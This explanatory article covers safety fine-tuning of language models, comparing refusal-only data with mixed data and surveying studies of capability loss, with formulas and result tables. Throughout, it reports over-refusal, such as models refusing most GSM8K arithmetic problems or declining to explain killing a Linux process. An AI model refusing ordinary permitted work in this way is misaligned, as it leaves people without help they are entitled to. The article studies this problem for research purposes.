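# Safety fine-tuning data: why training on refusals alone can cost a model more ability than training on diverse examples

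## Safety training data, refusals and the ways a model can lose ability

Safety fine-tuning is the further training of an already capable language model so that it stops helping with harmful requests. In the simplest version, a developer collects requests the model should refuse, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusals. A training set made up only of these pairs is called refusal-only data. Training on it usually makes the model refuse such requests, but the model often starts refusing harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. It may also get worse at mathematics, programming or general knowledge, even though the training set didn't include those subjects. A drop in measured performance on ordinary tasks is called a capability loss, whatever its cause. Mixing helpful answers into the training data often reduces this loss.

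### From raw text to a model that refuses

A language model is a large neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, divides training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the structure of language and a great deal about the world by predicting the next token in a body of text, which was 15.6 trillion tokens long for the largest Llama 3 model. Post-training covers all later training, including the safety work.

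A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a pretrained Llama 3.1 completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a post-trained model of the same size, names the president, gives the dates of office and stops. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good answers, accounts for the basic change from continuing text to answering questions.

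Safety examples normally make up a small part of this second stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe uses 2.1 million examples of requests with answers, followed by 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. One collection of ordinary chats supplies about 302,000 of the examples, and one set of logic puzzles about 160,000. CoCoNot, a safety set about requests that a model should not simply comply with, supplies 10,957, or roughly one in two hundred. Training only on refusals is the opposite extreme. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) uses it explicitly as a diagnostic, to see what refusals do when no other data balances them. It can also happen when someone adds refusals to a finished model without having its makers' data.

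Three training methods recur in the literature. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given answer $y$ to a given prompt $x$. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative log-probability of the answer, added up over its tokens:

$$l(x, y; \theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The sum normally excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write answers rather than questions. SFT only trains the model to make the given answers more likely, and its data contains no examples of what to avoid.

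Preference training supplies them. Its commonest form, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes a prompt with two answers, one chosen ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$), and compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy of the model from before, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

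The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The chosen answer to a harmful prompt is the refusal, but a refusal can be the rejected answer when the prompt is harmless. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), on safety training in many languages, pairs a helpful answer (chosen) with an over-refusal (rejected), using a refusal that arose naturally if there is one and a forced one otherwise. A single record can thus mark a refusal as the wrong answer to a particular prompt, which an SFT record cannot do.

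In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and the update makes highly rated answers likelier. The rating may come from a reward model trained on human comparisons, or from a fixed rule. Most versions also subtract a penalty for the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

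$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

SFT usually has no such constraint, and its training answers usually don't come from the model itself. Both differences matter to later arguments about why models lose ability.

### Four kinds of training example

The records below are invented, but they have the usual form: a prompt and the answer that the model should learn to give.

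| Kind of example | Prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | Write a text message that tricks my grandmother into telling me her bank PIN. | I can't help with that. |
| Harmless look-alike, answered | Write a text message that warns my grandmother about people who ask for her bank PIN. | Hi Gran, the bank will never ring to ask for your PIN. If anyone does, hang up and call me. |
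| General task, answered | A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey? | 2 hours 35 minutes. |
| Harmful request, met with a safe alternative | Write a text message that tricks my grandmother into telling me her bank PIN. | I won't write that, since it would deceive her to get at her money. If she wants help with her account, her bank can authorise a relative to act for her, and I can explain how that usually works. |

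Refusal-only data consists entirely of records like the one at the top. The harmless look-alike and the general task are both positive examples, which show the model giving a useful answer. The look-alike shares most of its words with the harmful request, so to fit both records, a model has to use what the person is asking for rather than react to "grandmother" or "bank PIN". The train question is unrelated to either message, but it may help the model keep an unrelated skill while it learns to refuse. The safe alternative keeps the harmful prompt but changes the answer, which still declines and adds an explanation and an offer of help.

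### The mixed objective

Much of the literature puts refusals and helpful answers into one formula. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \alpha \sum_{D_h} l(x_h, y_r; \theta) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{D_b} l(x_b, y_a; \theta), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The set $D_h$ holds harmful prompts $x_h$ with refusals $y_r$, and $D_b$ holds harmless prompts $x_b$ with helpful answers $y_a$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two sets. At $\alpha = 1$ the second sum is zero, so the model trains only on refusals.

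A model that distinguished perfectly between harmful and harmless requests would have a low loss in that case, but so would one that gave the same refusals to every prompt, because no term in the formula penalises refusing a harmless request. Whether training ends up near the first model or the second depends on where it starts and on how learning spreads from one prompt to another, not on the objective. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* shows that training can lead to near-blanket refusal. Three of its five models were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts within ten training steps, and the other two were doing so within thirty.

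The number $\alpha$ can mislead because the formula sums losses instead of averaging them, so the size of each set also affects the balance. Suppose there are 250 refusals and $\alpha$ is 0.2. With 250 helpful answers, the helpful side carries four times the total weight of the refusals (200 against 50). With 22,000 helpful answers and the same $\alpha$, it carries 352 times the weight. These sizes are close to those of two harmless sets that Xue and colleagues compared, which had 248 and about 22,000 examples. Software that averages over fixed batches of each kind would remove the effect of set size, so two studies that both report $\alpha = 0.2$ may have trained on different balances. Length also matters if the loss is summed over tokens, since a 300-token worked solution then counts for far more than a ten-token refusal. Other researchers drop the weight and choose proportions instead.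 The Arabic study tried mixtures from 70% harmless examples and 30% refusals up to 95% and 5%.

Xue and colleagues also use the same formula beyond plain SFT. In one variant, the target answer begins with a few compliant words and then turns into a refusal, which trains the model to stop after it has started to comply. Another variant uses reinforcement learning, with a rule that checks whether the answer is harmful.

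### Three reasons for a lower score

Suppose a model solved 80% of a set of arithmetic problems before safety fine-tuning and solves 50% afterwards. There are three possible explanations for the drop, the most obvious being that the model has become worse at arithmetic.

A model that scores lower on a mathematics test after safety training may be refusing problems it could still solve. Xue and colleagues took a Llama 3 model that someone had earlier altered to stop it refusing, and trained it on refusals mixed with general instruction data. Before this training, the model refused none of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. Afterwards it refused 95.75% of them, so it could not have scored above about 4% even if its arithmetic was intact. The team counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", a simple method that misses unusual wordings.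 Over-refusal is an old complaint about chat models. Lambert recalls a model from the Llama 2 period, in 2023, that would not explain how to "kill" a Linux process, the ordinary term for stopping a program, because it said harming living beings is wrong. Lambert attributes this partly to training and partly to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation.

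The model may also answer in a form that the test cannot parse. Many tests search the output for a fixed pattern, such as a number in a box or a letter after the words "the answer is". Two popular sets of mathematics training data use different answer formats, and Lambert reports that training on both can give worse results than training on one. Changes in prompt formatting can lower a score from 60% to nearly zero. A training set full of short apologies also teaches a format, and a model that now replies in one short sentence may leave out the line that the grader searches for.

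The remaining possibility is that the model can no longer retrieve the answer or work it out. This is forgetting in the everyday sense, though the knowledge may still be stored and recoverable. Researchers call that case spurious forgetting.

How a test is scored determines which of these causes can affect the result. A multiple-choice test can be scored without the model writing anything, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. A model that would have refused in writing can still give the correct letter the highest probability. If the same model has to write out its answer and refuses, it is marked wrong. Two studies can therefore correctly report different losses on the same benchmark.

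The tests that come up most often are these.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of 57 school, university and professional subjects, by multiple choice |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition-style mathematics problems, from a larger set called MATH |
| GPQA | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, by multiple choice |
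| HumanEval | Writing short Python functions, which must pass automatic checks |
| XSTest | Over-refusal: safe prompts that sound dangerous, with truly unsafe ones for contrast |
| HEx-PHI, SORRY-Bench, JailbreakBench | The share of harmful requests that the model goes along with; 330, 450 and 100 requests respectively |

The harmful-request tests have a weakness similar to that of counting refusals. When the grader checks only for refusal phrases, it counts any reply without one as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless or garbled.

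On some ability tests, a small model can lose only a few points by forgetting. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion weights, scored 84.5% on GSM8K and 72.6% on HumanEval after Meta's post-training, but only 32.8% on GPQA, where guessing among four options gives 25%. If that model forgot all its science, its GPQA score would fall by about eight points. A score well below 25% on a four-option test is more likely to come from refusals or unreadable answers than from forgetting, since a model that knows nothing can still guess. Very small changes on any test may be noise. Lambert cites the Olmo 3 team's finding that scores on most post-training tests vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 to 1.5 points when nothing in the set-up changes.

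### The alignment tax

The worry that making a model safer or better behaved would reduce its ability predates most of this work. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, described it as a possible "tax" on performance that would leave aligned models weaker than raw ones. They tested a mild intervention, a long prompt of fourteen invented conversations in which a polite, helpful and accurate assistant never refused a request. In some runs they trained the model to behave as though the prompt were always there. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did markedly worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion weights did better. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger interventions might still reduce ability.

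*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, first by supervised fine-tuning on people's demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on people's preferences. The prompts, most of them from users, covered story writing, brainstorming, summaries and questions. People much preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's. Even so, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP tests), choosing sensible continuations of a text (HellaSwag) and translating French into English.

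The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during the reinforcement learning. To the usual reward and KL penalty Ouyang and colleagues added a third term,

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(x)\right],$$

which rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. It plays much the same part as the $(1-\alpha)$ term in the mixed objective. The losses shrank on all the affected tests, and on HellaSwag the model overtook GPT-3, though it still trailed on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Raising the KL penalty instead, to hold the model nearer to its starting point, worked less well: it cut the reward considerably and never fully restored DROP or SQuAD.

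InstructGPT lost some ability even though its training data was varied and almost entirely helpful. This complicates any simple account that blames refusals, and it shows that a broad set of useful answers does not guarantee that every skill survives. Adding text of the kind from which the model had first learned those skills helped. During training, the labelers put helpfulness to the user first, and the finished model would follow a harmful instruction in most cases. Ouyang and colleagues left teaching the model to refuse to later work.

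## How much ability refusal-only training costs

Two studies from 2025 directly measured how much ability models lose when trained on narrow safety data. Each trained copies of finished models on different safety sets and compared the copies' scores with the originals'. In both, the narrower set usually lowered scores more, though the amount varied enormously between models and tests. Later studies found results ranging from a heavier loss to none.

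### Refusals with and without general data

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, compared refusal-only data with a mixture. The refusal-only set held 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which use a trick to try to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. GPT-4 wrote a safe answer to each. The mixture kept all 4,000 and added 12,000 examples from OpenOrca, a large collection of instruction tasks with GPT-4's answers. Both sets contain the same refusals, so any difference in the results must come from the extra examples.

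The main experiment used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Full-parameter SFT ran for three passes over the data at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ (which sets how far each step moves the weights). The team also ran one pass of DPO, with the safe answer as chosen and an unsafe answer as rejected. In the DPO mixture, 12,000 pairs of better and worse helpful answers replaced OpenOrca.

The harmful-response rates below come from WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, with a second model as judge. All figures are percentages.

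| Model | Training | Harmful-response rate | MMLU | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (baseline) | 40.05 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| | SFT, refusals only | 0.05 | 67.22 | 60.4 | 79.69 |
| | SFT, mixed | 16.25 | 68.84 | 61.4 | 79.94 |
| | DPO, refusals only | 15.95 | 69.98 | 66.4 | 80.55 |
| | DPO, mixed | 29.95 | 70.50 | 69.2 | 82.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (baseline) | 18.30 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
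| | SFT, refusals only | 0.05 | 9.34 | 32.6 | 66.28 |
| | SFT, mixed | 15.30 | 63.41 | 42.0 | 64.63 |
| | DPO, refusals only | 6.45 | 11.83 | 45.8 | 67.40 |
| | DPO, mixed | 21.15 | 54.98 | 47.4 | 64.51 |
| Mistral 7B | None (baseline) | 56.70 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| | SFT, refusals only | 0.00 | 6.25 | 0.4 | 38.96 |
| | SFT, mixed | 29.35 | 55.50 | 14.4 | 39.85 |
| | DPO, refusals only | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 21.70 |
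| | DPO, mixed | 37.20 | 53.04 | 11.4 | 38.65 |

The most striking losses are on MMLU, where SFT on refusals alone lowered Llama's score by 45 points and Mistral's by 51. With OpenOrca added to the training data, Mistral came within two points of its baseline and Llama scored nine points above its baseline. Qwen lost only three points after training on refusals alone, but the larger Qwen2.5-14B fell from 75.49 to 45.18. With OpenOrca added, Qwen2.5-14B scored 74.68.

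Much of this drop may not be lost knowledge. Mou and colleagues counted an MMLU answer as correct only if the model's written reply began with the right letter, so a correct answer that opened with a sentence scored nothing. Llama's 9.34 and Mistral's 6.25 are far below the 25 that guessing would give, and when the team read these models' outputs, they found frequent refusals of harmless instructions. Llama's rise above its own baseline also suggests that the scores depend on how the model replies. The 12,000 OpenOrca examples are more likely to have taught it to put the letter first than to have taught it nine points' worth of history and law.

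Training Llama with DPO on refusals alone cut its MMLU score to 11.83 but left its MATH-500 score unchanged at 45.8. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o marks conversations out of ten, fell only from 7.43 to 7.37. A model that had forgotten most of its general knowledge would be unlikely to converse that well.

MATH-500 is probably the better guide, since the model has to reason step by step before answering. Llama lost 13.2 points there with refusals alone and 3.8 with the mixture. Mistral could solve few of the problems before fine-tuning; it fell almost to zero with refusals alone and gained slightly with the mixture. The mixture made almost no difference for Qwen, which lost 10.8 points without OpenOrca and 9.8 with it, a gap of five problems out of 500. The experiment had no version trained on OpenOrca alone, so Qwen's remaining loss could come from the refusals or from the OpenOrca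 answers.

SFT hardly reduced coding scores. All three models stayed within about two and a half points of their baselines when trained on refusals alone, and Llama did slightly worse with the mixture than without it. However, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen lost nearly ten points on HumanEval, which the mixture fully restored.

DPO reduced ability less than SFT did on Qwen and Llama, but it also left them easier to jailbreak. After DPO on the mixed data, Llama was slightly less safe on WildJailbreak than the original model (21.15% against 18.30%). On Mistral, DPO reduced ability more than SFT did, roughly halving the HumanEval score.

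Two further tests, both using full-parameter SFT on Qwen and Llama, varied the general data. The first compared OpenOrca with UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, and with LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen questions and answers. LIMA led to the largest gain in safety and the largest loss of ability, while OpenOrca led to the smallest loss of ability and a smaller gain in safety. However, LIMA supplied only 1,030 examples and the other two 10,000 each, and the second test suggests that the amount of data may explain much of the difference. In that test, raising the number of OpenOrca examples from 4,000 to 20,000 while keeping refusals at 4,000 preserved more ability but weakened the safety gain.

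The size of a weight update is a poor predictor of how much ability the model loses. Mou and colleagues measured the change in each weight matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared changes) and found that the mixture moved the weights considerably further than refusals alone. Their LoRA runs also moved most layers further than full-parameter training, even though they kept nearly all of the model's ability on refusal-only data. The measurements suggest that general data does not work by holding the model closer to where it started.

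### Short refusals and reasoned refusals

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Training a model to do this often weakens its refusals, so developers may add safety fine-tuning afterwards. The paper calls the reasoning accuracy lost in this fine-tuning the "safety tax".

Their main model was s1.1-32B, a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 examples from one of two datasets, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. DirectRefusal, which they built, puts the same short thought before every refusal: "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain, from an earlier project, has several paragraphs of reasoning that discuss the particular request. They took 1,000 directly harmful requests from it.

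| Version | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

AIME24 consists of 30 hard competition problems, and the harmful-response rate is based on 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection. DirectRefusal lowered the average by 30.9 points and SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. After DirectRefusal, the model did worse on all three tests than the ordinary Qwen model did before reasoning training. The AIME24 scores deserve little weight by themselves, because SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to three problems.

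The team then repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 15.2 points and that of LIMO-32B by 14.6. SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by 8.1 points but the DeepSeek model's by only 1.0, which is two questions if the test was the usual 198-question version. Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score so little because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's answers. SafeChain also made the DeepSeek model only slightly safer, lowering its harmful-response rate from 50.7% to 42.1%.

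### Models that are not equally safe

The easiest way for a model to keep its abilities through safety training is to learn very little from it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

$$\mathcal{T}(\theta;\theta_0) = \max\big(\mathcal{J}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{J}(\theta),\, 0\big),$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta$ are the weights before and after safety training and $\mathcal{J}$ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks. Nothing in the formula refers to safety. A model that ignored its safety data completely would have a tax of zero, so two taxes are comparable only if the models ended up about equally safe.

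In both 2025 comparisons, models gave fewer harmful answers after training on refusals alone than after training on diverse examples. s1.1-32B answered 0.8% of harmful requests harmfully after DirectRefusal and 30.8% after SafeChain. On WildJailbreak, the rate for the SFT versions of Llama was 0.05% with refusals alone and 15.30% with the mixture, compared with 18.30% for untrained Llama. The mixture helped more on SALAD-Bench, another collection of harmful requests, where it lowered the rate from 24.62% to 3.22%, but refusals alone lowered it to 0.02%.

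A crude correction is to divide the accuracy lost by the safety gained. On s1.1-32B, DirectRefusal lowered average accuracy by about half a point for each point it took off the harmful-response rate, and SafeChain by about a quarter of a point. SafeChain still looks better, but the ratio assumes that each point of safety takes away the same amount of accuracy, and the last few points could easily take away the most. The ratio makes no sense on LIMO, where SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by eight points while the harmful-response rate rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model can therefore lose ability without becoming any safer, so refusing doesn't fully explain the safety tax.

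Another approach is to compare versions that happen to have similar harmful-response rates. In Mou and colleagues' results on WildJailbreak, the rate was 15.95% for Qwen after DPO on refusals alone and 16.25% for Qwen after SFT on the mixture. The refusal-only version did better on all the ability tests, scoring five points higher on MATH-500 and 7.64 against 6.80 on MT-Bench. This shows that, for this model, the choice of method mattered more than whether the data was narrow. It does not show that general data is useless, because the two versions differ in training method as well as data.

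*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) used a more systematic method, saving the model after every pass over the data and plotting each saved version's accuracy against its safety. To compare LoRA settings, it kept only the versions that no other version beat on both measures, known as the Pareto frontier. A setting whose frontier lies above another's gives higher accuracy at the same level of safety. The paper's full-parameter runs used DirectRefusal on three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. Safety improved substantially on all three and reasoning accuracy fell, which supports the basic finding of Huang and colleagues. Comparing frontiers for refusals alone and for a mixture, under the same training method, would settle much of the argument about whether refusal-only data reduces ability more.

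Mou and colleagues' mixture was four times as large as the refusal set, so the model took more training steps. The mixture also trained it to give direct answers to ordinary questions, which their MMLU scoring rewards. The results are good evidence that adding OpenOrca to a fixed set of refusals usually preserves test scores, but they can't separate the effect of the added examples' variety from that of their number or of the weaker refusals that came with them. Adding 12,000 examples of a single harmless task to the refusals instead would help to separate these effects.

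*Safety Tax* compares two safety datasets that are the same size and cover about equally narrow ranges of tasks. Neither contains general data, so the comparison doesn't show whether mathematics problems or chat would have protected the model. The datasets differ in their answers. DirectRefusal repeats one thought a thousand times, while SafeChain has the model reason at length about a new request each time. They also draw on different prompts and sources of answers, and SafeChain trains on far more text. The gap in ability might therefore come from repetition, from teaching a reasoning model to stop reasoning, or from who wrote the answers.

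### Larger losses, smaller losses and none

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the DirectRefusal experiment with the same learning rate and number of passes in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. One of them, Tiansheng Huang, had led the original study, so this is not a fully independent check. On s1.1-32B, the GPQA score fell from 60.1 to 35.4, almost the same result as in the original study. MATH-500 fell by 18 points, compared with 43 in the original.

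The smaller s1.1-7B lost more. Its average score on four reasoning tests fell from 57.8 before safety training to 18.5 after DirectRefusal. The average was higher after training on either of two datasets of about 1,000 examples that include reasoning. It was 40.7 after STAR-1, where the reasoning is based on written safety policies. It was 21.1 after R1-ACT, where the reasoning follows a fixed sequence of understanding the request, judging whether it is harmful, and deciding what to do.

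This comparison is useful because the three models were nearly equally safe across three tests of harmful and jailbreak prompts. The share of safe responses was 99.5% for DirectRefusal and 98.4% for both STAR-1 and R1-ACT. Despite their equal safety scores, the STAR-1 model lost 17 points of reasoning and the R1-ACT model lost 37. Training on reasoned refusals can evidently still reduce ability a lot. Blanket refusal doesn't explain R1-ACT's larger loss, because that model still answered 81% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, compared with about half for each of the other two. Whether models count as equally safe can depend on the test, however. On BeaverTails, the harmful-response rate was 1.2% for DirectRefusal, 17.1% for STAR-1 and 40.0% for R1-ACT.

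Reasoning accuracy also falls as the number of refusal examples grows. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on increasingly large samples of DirectRefusal, starting with 100 examples, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4%. Most of the safety gain came from the first few examples. Ten examples raised the share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, and a thousand raised it only ten points further. Some of the lost accuracy in these experiments may therefore come from training long after the model has learned to refuse. Xie and colleagues' main proposal, to have the model rewrite the safety answers in its own words before training on them, recovered much of the lost accuracy without adding any general data.

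*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) mostly found little or no loss of ability. The study trained four reasoning models on 1,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, plus 100 similar-looking but harmless prompts with helpful answers. It kept the prompts much the same and varied the form of the refusals. One version used an empty chain of thought followed by a stock apology, while another checked the request against a fixed list of eight kinds of harm before refusing. The table gives average accuracy on two mathematics tests and a coding test, with the harmful-response rate in brackets.

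| Model | Before | Apology without reasoning | Fixed checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 (63.3) | 58.4 (63.3) | 57.4 (4.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 (60.0) | 44.3 (34.7) | 45.3 (7.3) |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 (60.0) | 66.8 (1.3) | 79.0 (2.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 (52.0) | 54.4 (26.7) | 74.8 (2.7) |

Judging by the attacks, the smallest model learned nothing from the stock apologies, which is why it lost no ability. On Qwen3-14B, the apology and the checklist made the model about equally safe, but the apology reduced its ability by 12 points more. On the 32-billion-weight model, the apology left the model less safe and reduced its ability more, so greater safety can't explain the extra loss. These comparisons are stronger than the one between DirectRefusal and SafeChain, although the harmful-response rates rest on only 50 requests,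 each put to the model in three ways. They also make repetition a less likely cause of the loss, since the checklist is nearly as repetitive as the apology but keeps some reasoning before the refusal.

Training on the apology hurt different abilities in different models. Qwen3-14B dropped from 63.9 to 25.9 on the coding test, while its mathematics score barely changed. The 32-billion-parameter model fell from 92.2 to 52.2 on MATH-500 but got slightly better at coding. A general loss of reasoning should have lowered both scores in each model. These models may have begun to skip their reasoning on certain kinds of prompt, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

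Zhang and colleagues also trained the smallest model on refusals alone, using three kinds of reasoned refusal and leaving out the 100 harmless examples. Reasoning accuracy in mathematics and code stayed close to the original model's. The harmful-response rate fell to between 1.3% and 2.0%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose as high as 54.7%. Reasoning also did not suffer as the safety set grew from 100 to 2,000 examples, whereas Xie and colleagues found that it declined with more DirectRefusal examples.

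The learning rate may account for part of that disagreement. Zhang and colleagues got their best results at $5 \times 10^{-6}$, a tenth of the rate in the two DirectRefusal studies, and reasoning declined markedly when they raised the rate well above that. But in Mou and colleagues' experiments, Llama and Qwen lost more than ten points on MATH-500 even at the lower rate of $10^{-6}$.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *ThinkSafe* that DirectRefusal did little harm to reasoning in most of their runs. They trained four sizes of Qwen3 with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, lost 4.3 points of average reasoning accuracy. The next two sizes lost less than a point, and the largest gained almost two. However, all four models refused many harmless XSTest prompts, with rates between 32% and 84%.

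SafeChain, which has broader data and longer answers than DirectRefusal, reduced reasoning ability more in three of the four models, reversing the order in the *Safety Tax* results. It also made every size of Qwen3 more likely to comply with the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, and the largest model's harmful-response rate rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. Lee and colleagues followed SafeChain's original training settings, and the original dataset is much bigger than the 1,000-example sample and includes harmless prompts.

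Under reinforcement learning, leaving out general data seems to reduce ability less. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on safety prompts and on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, then repeated the training without the reasoning tasks. The two versions refused about equally well, with 99.6% and 98.3% safe responses on StrongREJECT. The version trained without the reasoning tasks scored 2.5 points lower on MATH-500 and 3.6 points lower on the coding test LiveCodeBench.

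Even that small gap overstates what the data contributed. The full method also removes the part of each safety update that would work against the reasoning tasks, so removing those tasks also disables this correction. With the tasks kept and only the correction switched off, the model scored 90.6 on MATH-500, the same as without the tasks. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 2.4 points higher than without them, a difference of four problems out of 166.

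## Why learning to refuse some prompts changes answers to others

A language model uses the same weights to answer every prompt. A training step that makes it more likely to refuse one prompt changes some of those weights, which also changes its answers to other prompts that depend on them.

### How an update reaches other prompts

Before it picks a token, a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Let $z(x)$ be the logits for prompt $x$ and $p(x)$ the resulting probabilities, and let $\mathbf{1}_y$ be a list with a 1 at the target token and 0 everywhere else. The difference $p(x)-\mathbf{1}_y$ is the error that SFT corrects. One training step of size $\eta$ on prompt $x$ changes the logits for another prompt $x'$ by about

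$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, K(x',x)\,\big(p(x)-\mathbf{1}_y\big), \qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top.$$

The matrix $K$ compares how the two prompts' logits respond to small changes in each weight. If the logits depended on separate weights, $K$ would be zero and training on one prompt would not affect the other's logits. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of this formula to safety training. It considers only the first token of the answer, because the rest depends heavily on it.

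The effect of a training step on the answer to another prompt therefore depends on how much the two prompts share inside the model and how far the model's prediction was from the supplied answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the error in SFT as an arrow from the model's prediction to the supplied answer. The arrow is long when the supplied answer is a refusal and the model was about to comply, and very short when the model would have given the supplied answer anyway.

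### A worked example

A simple example can use one number per prompt, the log-odds of refusal $s=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is now the probability that the model refuses. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of refusal. The figures below are invented.

Before training on refusals, a model's log-odds of refusing a harmless question about removing a wine stain are −4.6 (a 1% chance). Its log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt start at −2 (12%), and the training raises them by 6, to +4 (98%). Part of that increase carries over to the wine-stain question.

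| Fraction carried over | Log-odds for the harmless prompt | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4.6 | 1% |
| 30% | −2.8 | 6% |
| 50% | −1.6 | 17% |
| 70% | −0.4 | 40% |
| All | +1.4 | 80% |

A model with a 40% probability of refusing a harmless question would refuse it four times in ten when sampling its responses. If it always wrote its most likely response, it would still answer the question, so a test run that way would record no over-refusal.

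Now suppose the training data also includes the wine-stain question with a helpful answer. The loss on the refusal example, $-\log p$, raises the log-odds of refusal with a strength of $1-p$, while the loss on the helpful example, $-\log(1-p)$, lowers them with a strength of $p$. At the start, these strengths are 0.88 for the refusal and 0.01 for the helpful answer. Even twenty such helpful examples for every refusal would have a combined strength of 0.2. The helpful example starts to matter once refusal has spread to its prompt. At a 40% chance of refusal, its strength is 0.4.

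If the model trains on both examples equally often, and 70% of each pull carries over to the other prompt, the log-odds change at these rates:

$$\dot s_h = (1-p_h) - 0.7\,p_b, \qquad \dot s_b = 0.7\,(1-p_h) - p_b,$$

with $h$ for the harmful prompt and $b$ for the harmless one. Solving these numerically gives a rise and a fall. The chance of refusing the wine-stain question climbs to about 9%, by which time the model refuses the harmful prompt 87% of the time. It then drops to about 2% as refusal of the harmful prompt reaches 98%. Without the helpful example, the figures at the same two points would be 13% and 40%. The helpful answer makes little difference early in training and a large one later.

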